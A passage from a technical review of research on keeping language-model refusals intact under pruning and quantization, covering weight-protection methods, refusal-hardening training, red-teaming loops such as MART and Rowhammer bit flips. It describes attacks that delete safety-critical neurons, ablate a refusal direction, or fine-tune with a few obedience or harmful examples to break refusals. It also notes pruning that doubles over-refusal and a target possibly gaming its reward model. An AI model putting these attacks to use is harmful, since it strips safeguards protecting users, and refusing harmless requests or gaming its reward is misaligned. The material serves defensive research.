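*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a language model's weights compromised safety. The paper's method, alignment-aware probe pruning, is designed to recognize harmful prompts and protect the parts of the network that the model may need in order to refuse them.

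Before deployment, the method records how active each channel is on ordinary text, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. A channel here is one input to a layer, together with the weights applied to it. When a new batch of prompts arrives, the software runs a small selection of its tokens a few layers ahead and compares the resulting activity with the harmless and harmful records, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the software first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then fills the remaining places with the channels that score highest on an ordinary measure of importance. For a layer with 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, the default settings reserve 300 of the 700 surviving places for the channels most active on harmful prompts.

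With this protection, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the test prompts at 30% pruning, compared with 38% under the same pruning without protection and 32% under random pruning. The protected model still answered 25.4% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 31.3% without protection, according to the paper's table (the figures in the text are 21.6% and 35.3%).

The method saves computation but not storage, because different prompts need different channels and the device must hold them all. It also creates a new vulnerability, because a harmful prompt whose activity resembles that of a harmless one would not trigger the protection. Patel and colleagues tested the method on new prompts from the collection they had used for their records, but not on attacks designed to evade the check.

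### Removing the weights behind unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, take the opposite approach and delete weights that contribute more to unsafe answers than to safe ones. They first collect the model's own safe and unsafe replies. For each weight they multiply its absolute value by the size of the activations it receives, counting only the tokens of the reply. This gives a score $S_u$ for unsafe replies and a score $S_s$ for safe ones, and the ratio

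$$I = \frac{S_u}{S_s + \epsilon}$$

is large for weights that matter mainly in unsafe replies. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The software finds the component of the network where these ratios stand out most, removes 10% of that component's weights, and scores the model again. It repeats this until it has removed 3% of the whole model's weights. A slower version, beam search, follows several possible sequences of removals and keeps those that damage unsafe replies most and safe replies least.

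The table shows beam search results for Mistral-7B and an 8-bit version of it. Utility is a score out of 10 for answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, before | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 16-bit, after | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| 8-bit, before | 20.7% | 21.0% | 8.13 |
| 8-bit, after | 3.83% | 41.0% | 7.13 |

Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but the model then refused nearly half of the harmless test requests. The paper's abstract describes the loss of utility as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled over-refusal rate. Much of the safety gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. In two larger Mistral models, unsafe answers fell to about 4% and over-refusal rose by only about 8 points.

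The pruned 16-bit model also resisted jailbreaks better. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters found by search, fell from 53.2% to 17.5%. The success rate of PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, fell from 54.0% to 21.8%.

Repeated removal seems to matter more here than it did for classifiers. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass cut unsafe answers only to 11.2% and reduced utility to 2.70. But that pass removed the same share from every component, while the repeated version removed weights mostly from a few. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of rescoring the model after each removal from the benefit of choosing the components well.

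Removing 3% of scattered weights barely makes a model smaller. It is more practical as a quick way to repair an already compressed model, because it needs no gradients. The faster version processed Mistral-7B in 455 seconds with 18 gigabytes of GPU memory.

### Making refusal depend on more of the network

If a few neurons control refusal, compression can accidentally damage them and an attacker can remove them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to spread refusal across more of the model. Their attacker has the weights and can delete neurons but cannot retrain the model, whereas the attackers considered so far could only use prompts.

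The method begins like one of these attacks, TwinBreak. It runs $n$ pairs of similar prompts, one harmful ($m_i$) and one harmless ($b_i$), and gives neuron $j$ the score

$$T_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| h_j(b_i) - h_j(m_i) \right|,$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. It marks the highest-scoring 1% in each layer as safety-critical, switches them off, and repeats the search until it has done so five times. Training then proceeds as follows:

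1. Turn all the marked neurons back on, but freeze their weights.
2. Switch off the highest-scoring group.
3. Train the rest of the model to prefer refusals over harmful replies.
4. After a set number of training steps, switch off the next group and continue, until all the marked neurons are off.
5. Restore all the neurons.

By the end of training, the model has to refuse without any of the neurons it originally used to do so. Restoring those neurons adds the old mechanism to the new one, but it also means the finished model is no smaller than the original.

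Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked the hardened models, rerunning TwinBreak's search for safety-critical neurons on each. They also used two other attacks on the models' internals: NeuroStrike, which selects neurons differently, and an attack that removes from the activations a single direction linked to refusal. The first three columns of results give average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last gives the average success rate of ten ways of rewording harmful prompts.

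| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The improvement against NeuroStrike and the refusal-direction attack is the best evidence that the training did more than hide neurons from TwinBreak. The reworded prompts are a less demanding test because they come from a fixed collection and no attacker adapted them to the hardened models. Running TwinBreak for 15 iterations instead of five raised harmfulness only to between 0.25 and 0.39, far below the level in the unprotected models.

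On Gemma-2-2B, preference training without switching off any neurons lowered TwinBreak's score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the marked neurons at once lowered it further, to 0.38, and doing so gradually lowered it to 0.23. These results support the gradual schedule, but it is unclear how stable they are, since longer training worsened the score to 0.32.

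Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% in the hardened models, which looks much better than the result of deleting unsafe weights. But the test used only 100 prompts, and the training data included the other 150 harmless prompts from the same collection, so harmless requests of a different kind would be a fairer test.

In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different training method. They switched off the safety-critical neurons only while training the model to refuse harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, they kept all the neurons on and trained the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original. They then searched each hardened model for its new safety-critical neurons and removed those. Across ten model configurations, the number of successful attacks, out of 313 prompts, fell from 80–279 to 1–44.

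Spreading refusal across the network might also help it survive ordinary compression, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't test this, since they neither quantized their hardened models nor pruned them to save space. A low attack success rate after heavy pruning wouldn't be enough to show that refusal had survived, because the model may have lost the ability to write coherent text. This happened when Ying and colleagues deleted 10% of the targeted neurons from a hardened Qwen2.5-3B, and the judge classed every reply as invalid.

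## Adjusting quantization to restore refusals and robustness

If a quantized model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, its developer can raise the bit width, switch rounding methods, change the calibration data, give the quantizer a different objective, or keep some weights at 16 bits. They can also briefly train the quantized model to restore refusals. The evidence on language models comes mostly from fixed lists of harmful requests, so it is more informative about restoring refusals than about stopping someone who is searching for a way around them.

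### Bit width and rounding method

Adding bits is the simplest change. *Q-resafe* audits Llama-2-7B-Chat at four different bit widths on AdvBench requests, using harmless conversations from UltraChat as calibration data. The 16-bit original complied with 0.3% of the requests. The table gives each build's attack success rate.

| Bit width | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
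| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

AQLM quantizes a trained model and then fine-tunes it. LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a quantized model.

Going from 4 bits to 3 raised the attack success rate by 8.5 to 25 points, more than going from 8 bits to 4, which raised it by at most 7. Kadadekar's GGUF builds follow the same pattern, with small changes at 4 bits and larger losses below that.

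The 8-bit row is harder to explain, because rounding to 8 bits barely changes a model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* tested the 8-bit method LLM.int8() on three other models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Attack success changed by -1.0 to +2.2 points on two sets of harmful requests. Something other than rounding probably contributed to the rates in the table. Fine-tuning is the obvious candidate for three of the four methods.

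The same paper compared five rounding methods. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. HEx-PHI is a set of 300 harmful requests, and MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages. The last three columns give the share of safe replies to MultiJail.

| Build | Bits | HEx-PHI attack success | Safe, English | Safe, Korean | Safe, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 9.7% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
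| FP8 | 8 | 9.7% | 82.3% | 14.6% | 30.4% |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 8.7% | 83.1% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| SmoothQuant | 8 | 10.3% | 82.2% | 13.0% | 26.5% |
| AWQ | 4 | 9.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| GPTQ | 4 | 11.0% | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |

The paper concludes that dynamic methods, which set activation scales for each input, are more stable than static ones, which fix them in advance. But bit width may account for most of the difference. Both dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits, while AWQ and GPTQ use 4, and SmoothQuant, a static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the dynamic ones on two of the three models. Results also varied by language. GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies by less than 5 points in English and by more than 16 in Arabic, so a developer who tests only in English would miss the larger drop.

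The third model, Gemma-7B, produced only invalid or irrelevant text after quantization with SmoothQuant. The automatic judges for HEx-PHI and another set of requests, Do-Not-Answer, still counted every reply as a successful attack. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would start trying to restore refusals in a model that could no longer produce usable text.

### Calibration data

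GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data only to decide how to round. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train on it, so harmful examples can teach the model to comply with harmful requests. *Q-resafe* tested this with ten examples at a time. In one condition the examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and in the other they contained nothing openly harmful but trained the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent. The table gives attack success rates for 4-bit builds of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last row gives the rates for the 16-bit model after the same kind of fine-tuning.

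| Model | Harmless data | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuned, not quantized | – | 68.2% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning causes most of the damage in the last two columns. Ten harmful examples took the unquantized model from 0.3% to 50.0%, and quantization added another 21 to 35 points. With 100 harmful examples, the unquantized model reached 80.3% and the three quantized builds reached 81.9% to 95.7%, so quantization added only 1.6 to 15.4 points.

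The harmless column has no such control, so nobody can tell how much of the rise to 17–42% comes from rounding. The test conditions may also have differed. According to the appendix, the fine-tuned builds received a system prompt telling them to always follow users' instructions, whereas the researchers first tested the original model with prompts designed to produce safe replies.

A developer who uses one of these methods should screen calibration data as carefully as training data. They should also run the same fine-tuning once without quantization. If the refusals disappear in that run too, a higher bit width won't bring them back.

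### Changing what the quantizer optimizes

Ordinary quantizers are designed to match the original model's outputs as closely as possible, and they treat an error that weakens a refusal like any other error of the same size. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025; PTQ is post-training quantization) adds a loss term to preserve the behaviour that safety training instilled. The method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, needs both the original model and the base model, the version from before instruction and safety training.

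The method leaves the original's weights alone and adjusts how the software prepares them for rounding. A layer that multiplies weights $W$ by activations $X$ gives the same result if a matrix $T$ rescales one and its inverse rescales the other:

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X).$$

For example, a weight of 0.1 times an activation of 50 equals a weight of 1 times an activation of 5, but an activation of 5 is easier to fit on a coarse grid. Before rounding, the choice of $T$ makes no difference to the output. After rounding it determines where the errors fall, and the method chooses $T$ to minimize

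$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{top}}\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{build}}\right) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{diff}}\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{build}}\right).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token. The left term pulls the build towards the original on the 500 tokens that are most likely under the original. The right term pushes the build away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the original and the base model differ most. Wee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75 and calibrated with 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, so the method needs no harmful prompts. It took 26 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights, while OSTQuant, the method it extends, took 22.

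They tested the objective on Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and activations. The four builds below differ only in what the software minimized while choosing $T$. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and SafetyBench is the multiple-choice safety test described earlier.

| Objective | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
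| KL, all tokens | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| KL, top tokens | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The contrastive objective recovered about half of the SafetyBench loss with little effect on the other scores. But Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen $\alpha$ and the number of tokens using the same test and model on which they measured this gain. Across seven token counts, the score varied unevenly between 57.0% and 60.1%, and the reported result is the highest. With the same settings, the method beat OSTQuant by only 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. These smaller gains may be a fairer estimate of its benefit.

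SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusals. The model with disabled refusals scored as well as the intact one. By contrast, in the comparison of rounding methods, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, although its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues did measure attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B and found that their build did best of those compared, but most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

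The loss also has a mathematical weakness. With all tokens included and $\alpha = 1$, it rewards a build for moving further from the base model than the original does. The paper's appendix incorrectly states that the loss is smallest in this case when the build matches the original exactly. For example, if there are only two tokens, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, a build that matches the original has a loss of -0.51. A build with 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of -1.47, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the second probability approaches zero. In the experiments, the all-token version reached a perplexity of about 69,000 at $\alpha = 1$. Restricting the push to 500 tokens kept perplexity at 8.43, so the restriction is essential in practice.

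Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair a different kind of damage, the refusals that a model loses when someone fine-tunes it for a new task. They first train a simple linear classifier, or probe, for each layer of the safety-trained model. The probe learns to separate the layer's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. When they later quantize the fine-tuned model, they choose the scaling and clipping of each layer to minimize

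$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h} \rVert^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(v^{\top}\hat{h} + b)}\right)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is its quantized version, and $v$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters. For a harmless prompt, $y$ is 0 and the quantizer reproduces the layer's output as usual. For a harmful prompt, $y$ is 1 and the quantizer pushes the activation towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Before the multiplication by $\lambda$, an activation on the boundary contributes 0.69 to the loss, one 3 units on the correct side contributes 0.05, and one 3 units on the wrong side contributes 3.05. The method needs harmful requests but no safe answers to them.

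Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 5% harmful examples, which raised the share of harmful replies on AdvBench to 40.4%. Their 8-bit version lowered that share to 7.9%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than a point. With 10% harmful examples, the share fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a model with 7 billion weights took 7 gigabytes of GPU memory and about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

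These are large effects for 8-bit settings, which normally leave behaviour almost unchanged. The main tables compare the method with other repairs for fine-tuned models, all of which leave the model unquantized, but not with ordinary 8-bit quantization of the same model. The probes learn from plain harmful requests, so the repair might do little against a jailbreak that produces activations like those of a harmless prompt.

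As a control, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on clean data without quantizing it. They found that 3.1% of its replies were harmful, far below the 17–42% in the *Q-resafe* audit. The training data and test prompts were different, but the comparison suggests that harmless fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the audit's losses.

### Repairing a build with its original as the teacher

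Q-resafe, the method that gives its paper its name, starts from a finished build and trains it to answer more like the original. It works as a feedback loop:

1. Give each calibration prompt to the original and to the build. Record the original's reply as the preferred one and the build's as the rejected one.
2. Score every weight in the build and mark the highest-scoring share $\tau$ as safety-critical.
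3. Use the preference pairs to compute a correction, and apply it only to the marked weights.
4. Round the correction to the build's own format and add it to the build's weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. After every $K$ training steps, go back to step 2 and mark the weights again, because the important ones may have changed.

The training in step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

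$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{Q}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{Q}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the old build, before the repair, and $\pi_Q$ is the new build, during it. $y_w$ is the original model's reply to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the old build's reply, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two builds are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls as the new build becomes more likely to give the original's reply and less likely to give the old build's. Because both ratios compare the new build with the old one, the loss falls by less and less as the new build moves further from the old.

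The score in step 2 is the size of a weight multiplied by the gradient for that weight:

$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_x}{\partial w} \right|,$$

averaged over the calibration prompts, where $\mathcal{L}_x$ measures how unlikely the model finds a given reply. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a much smaller weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 4 scores 0.08 and ranks higher.

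The correction takes the form

$$Q = Q_0 + \mathrm{Quant}\left(M \odot AB\right),$$

where $M$ is a mask with ones for the marked weights. $A$ and $B$ are a tall matrix and a wide one whose product has the same shape as the weight matrix. Training two thin matrices normally takes far less memory than training the full one. But the main experiments used a thickness, or rank, of 2,048, and for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns that gives $A$ and $B$ together exactly as many entries as the matrix itself. (The appendix gives a rank of 128, which would save a lot.) The published algorithm also applies the masks to $A$ and $B$ separately. Each entry of $A$ influences a whole row of the product, so the correction can reach weights that the score did not mark.

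*Q-resafe* tested the effect of $\tau$ on a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmless conversations as training data. The 16-bit original scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, which rates answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
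| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair clearly works on these requests, but the paper's explanation is less convincing. It argues that changing only the essential weights keeps the model useful, yet MT-Bench scores rose with every increase in the share of weights updated and were highest when all of them were updated. The only benefit of selecting weights in this table was shorter computing time. An update to 60% of the weights also seems too large to call a patch.

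The ablation also doesn't show that the score finds the right weights. No repair takes place at $\tau = 0$, yet the paper attributes the jump to 42.2% at that setting to the lack of weight identification. Updating a random 60% of the weights would have tested the score, but the paper reports no such run. It also doesn't vary $K$, which was 1,000 steps by default. If every step used at least one example, the runs on 10 to 100 harmful examples lasted at most 500 steps, so the software would have marked the weights only once.

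Ordinary DPO without a mask was just as effective. On models quantized with LLM-QAT and QLoRA, it lowered attack success to 1.5% and 2.4%, compared with 1.6% and 2.4% for Q-resafe. But Q-resafe needed less compute, taking 1.2 GPU hours instead of 9.6 and 3.8.

The repair is also incomplete in harder conditions. The repaired build complied with 5.9% of requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. With ten harmful examples as calibration data, it complied with 13.5%, far below the 71–85% for the unrepaired builds but well above the original's rate.

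Step 1 labels the original's reply as the better one, whatever it contains. If the original complies with a request and the build refuses, training on the pair pushes the build to comply. Because step 1 runs only once, all the rejected replies come from the build before the repair, so training never includes the repaired version's failures. *Q-resafe* reports no attack designed against the repaired builds. It also reports no test of over-refusal, although a repair can make a model refuse more harmless requests, as Si and colleagues' pruning did.

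### The price of 16-bit weights

Instead of retraining, a developer can leave the most important weights unrounded. If a share $f$ of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is

$$16f + 4(1-f) = 4 + 12f \text{ bits per weight.}$$

Protecting 5% of the weights uses an average of 4.6 bits per weight, which is close to what many 4-bit formats already use when their scales are included. Protecting 60% uses 11.2 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights would then take 9.8 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 at 4 bits, 7 at 8 bits and 14 at 16 bits. The file also has to record which weights are protected, and a simple map of one bit per weight adds almost another gigabyte.

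*Q-resafe* used this approach for AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning. The researchers scored the original's weights, kept the critical ones at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4. They tested the result with a decoding attack, which leaves the prompt unchanged but alters how the software picks each token, for example by sampling more randomly. The paper's most striking result, a 42.4% attack success rate for 4-bit AWQ, comes from this test. The original scored 25.1% under the same sampling setting, so quantization added about 17 points. An appendix table instead compares the 42.4% with 0.3% for the original, which makes the increase look like 42 points. Across the six sampling settings, AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 points, while the version with 16-bit critical weights stayed within 1.3 points of the original.

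Protection restored the original model's behaviour, but the paper doesn't give the share of weights kept at 16 bits in this experiment. If it used the paper's default $\tau$ of 60%, the "4-bit" model averaged 11.2 bits per weight and was larger than an ordinary 8-bit one.

Critical weight protection (2026) states its share openly, and it is again 60%. The method scores each weight $\theta$ by

$$S(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),$$

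where each $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss over 128 examples. The examples for $I_{\text{safe}}$ come from AdvBench and those for $I_{\text{gen}}$ from ordinary instructions. Subtracting the second term lowers the rank of weights that matter for everything the model does. The method adds a similar score for fairness, computed from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and keeps the weights with the highest totals.

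The researchers also compared their score with Q-resafe's. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ, along with the average bits that each share implies.

| Share at 16 bits | Average bits | Do-Not-Answer, new score | Do-Not-Answer, Q-resafe's score | HEx-PHI, new score | HEx-PHI, Q-resafe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AWQ) | 4.0 | 5.96% | 5.96% | 9.00% | 9.00% |
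| 20% | 6.4 | 4.79% | 3.44% | 6.67% | 9.33% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.08% | 4.01% | 7.00% | 8.00% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.26% | 3.80% | 7.33% | 8.33% |
| All (original) | 16.0 | 6.07% | 6.07% | 9.67% | 9.67% |

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* concludes that the new score works better, but the results on attack success are mixed. At every share, Q-resafe's score did better on Do-Not-Answer and the new one did better on HEx-PHI, where the differences were between three and eight requests out of 300. Attack success was about as low at 20% as at 60%, so it gives no reason to use the larger share, although accuracy on SafetyBench was about 2 points lower at 20%.

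Most of the protected builds also refused more than the original, which is odd for a method meant to preserve the original's behavior. AWQ alone had hardly changed attack success on this model, so there was little to restore. On MultiJail, the share of safe replies in Korean was 15.2% for the original, 9.6% for AWQ alone and 66.1% for the protected build. In Arabic, the shares were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Keeping more weights exact should bring a build closer to the original, so preservation can't explain gains of more than 50 points over the original in both languages.

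The remaining rounding errors may have happened to push the model towards refusal; Kaya found that a particular pattern of errors can do this. Alternatively, the protected build may have produced fewer invalid replies, which MultiJail's judge counts separately from safe and unsafe ones. A developer who saw such a jump should read the replies and test for over-refusal before crediting the method with it. The paper acknowledges that its tests included no adaptive jailbreaks.

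The most important comparison for both methods is with an 8-bit build, which takes less space than a build with 60% of its weights at 16 bits, runs on standard software, and stayed close to the original model in the rounding comparison. Protecting weights is worthwhile only if it works with a small share of them, and evidence is missing for shares below 20%.

### Limiting error growth in image classifiers

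For image classifiers, the aim is robust accuracy under small changes to the image. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin et al., 2019) is the best-known attempt to build this into quantization. The paper considers how rounding can remove a small disturbance or enlarge it, depending on how much earlier layers have amplified it. On a grid with a step of 0.1, a clean activation of 0.22 rounds to 0.2. If the attack moves it to 0.24, it still rounds to 0.2 and the attack has no effect. But if earlier layers have amplified the disturbance so that the attacked value is 0.26, it rounds to 0.3, and a difference of 0.04 becomes 0.1.

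Lin and colleagues measured how rounding activations to 3 bits affected the disturbance an attack caused in a classifier. Rounding reduced the disturbance after the first layer when the attack changed pixels by up to about 3 on the 255-point scale, and increased it for larger changes. The disturbance then grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits.

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. With 20 layers that each stretch by a factor of 1.2, a disturbance can grow 38-fold. If no layer stretches by more than 1, it can't grow at all. Defensive Quantization therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

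$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{l} \left\lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \right\rVert^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when a layer preserves all distances and grows when the layer strongly stretches some directions. Barsbey and colleagues later linked these sensitive directions to compressibility.

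The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack with a maximum change of 8/255.

| Training | Full precision | 4-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With the penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) | 49.1% | 49.8% | 51.3% |

The penalty removed the disadvantage of low precision. It also helped the full-precision network by about 10 points, so most of the gain comes from controlling the stretch. Rounding adds only 1 or 2 points.

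One-step attacks are weak, though. Under PGD with ten steps and the same limit, a normally trained network kept 1% accuracy and one with Defensive Quantization kept 4%. The method was more useful when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. That comparison predates AutoAttack, so the true figures are probably lower. Lin and colleagues state that their method consistently improves robustness to black-box attacks, but in their CIFAR-10 results without adversarial training, accuracy on PGD images transferred from another network fell from 64% to 50%. Today a developer would add the penalty to adversarial fine-tuning of the compressed network and check its benefit with stronger attacks.

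None of these methods protects the stored weights. An attacker who can disturb a device's memory may flip individual bits, for instance with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory until bits in neighbouring rows change. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes an earlier attack that flipped about 13 well-chosen bits in classifiers with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights and made them misclassify almost every input.

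Quantization limits the damage from a single bit flip. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight moves the stored integer by 8. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.2, stored as 2, becomes -0.6, stored as -6. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply the value by $2^{128}$, and the same review cites an attack in which a network lost more than 90% of its accuracy after one bit was flipped. Training on altered images or prompts doesn't prepare a model for altered weights, so a developer whose threat model includes memory faults has to add bit flips to each round as a separate attack.

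## Training against an attacker that also learns

Most of the language-model repairs described so far used a fixed collection of prompts. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse those prompts, a low attack success rate on them is weak evidence that the model would resist whatever an attacker tries next. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked a model with suffixes found by GCG, the search for character strings mentioned earlier. Of the methods they compared, GCG drew the most harmful replies in the first round, but it lost much of its effect after only one round of safety fine-tuning. The suffixes were ungrammatical strings at the end of a request, so the model could easily learn to recognize them. Training on them did little to help it resist attacks in ordinary wording.

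*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch. An attacker trained on a static model overfits to weaknesses that the next version no longer has, and the defender is always training on old attacks. The usual remedy is to retrain the attacker too. The attacker is a language model that receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to make the target comply. In each round, it learns from the prompts that worked on the current target, and the target learns to resist them.

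### Four rounds of MART

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming) is an early example from Meta. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. Ge and colleagues started both the attacker and the target from a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights that could follow instructions but had little safety training. They also wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts and used roughly 1,700 of them to teach the attacker to imitate: given one harmful prompt, it had to write another on the same topic and in the same style. Each round then had five steps:

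1. The attacker takes prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models, trained to predict human ratings, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. The software pairs each one with the older prompt it came from, so the attacker learns to turn one successful attack into another.
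5. Answers that score well on both safety and helpfulness become training data for the target.

Step 5 discourages blunt refusals. One such refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not qualify. Few answers qualified in the first round, and the researchers added some that the target had written under a special safety instruction.

The table shows violation rates, meaning the share of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5. SafeEval contains prompts from the researchers' own collection that they kept out of training, and Anthropic Harmless is an outside collection. The last row covers the new attacks written in each round.

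| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the violation rate on both fixed collections fell by about a third, while the rate on new attacks rose slightly. A developer who tested only with the fixed prompts would have missed that the attacker was still keeping up with the target. By round 4, the rate on new attacks had dropped to 10.2%. Either the target had become hard to attack or this attacker could no longer find new kinds of attack, and the results don't show which. Ge and colleagues stopped after that round because too few attacks succeeded to train the next one, and they suggested bringing in other attack methods or people.

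The safety reward model both selected the training data and measured the result, so the target may partly have learned to produce responses that it scores highly. On SafeEval, the reward model measured an 85% fall in violations. Human annotators confirmed a real but smaller improvement, with violations falling by a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness scores dropped by 3 to 4% between rounds 1 and 4.

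### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

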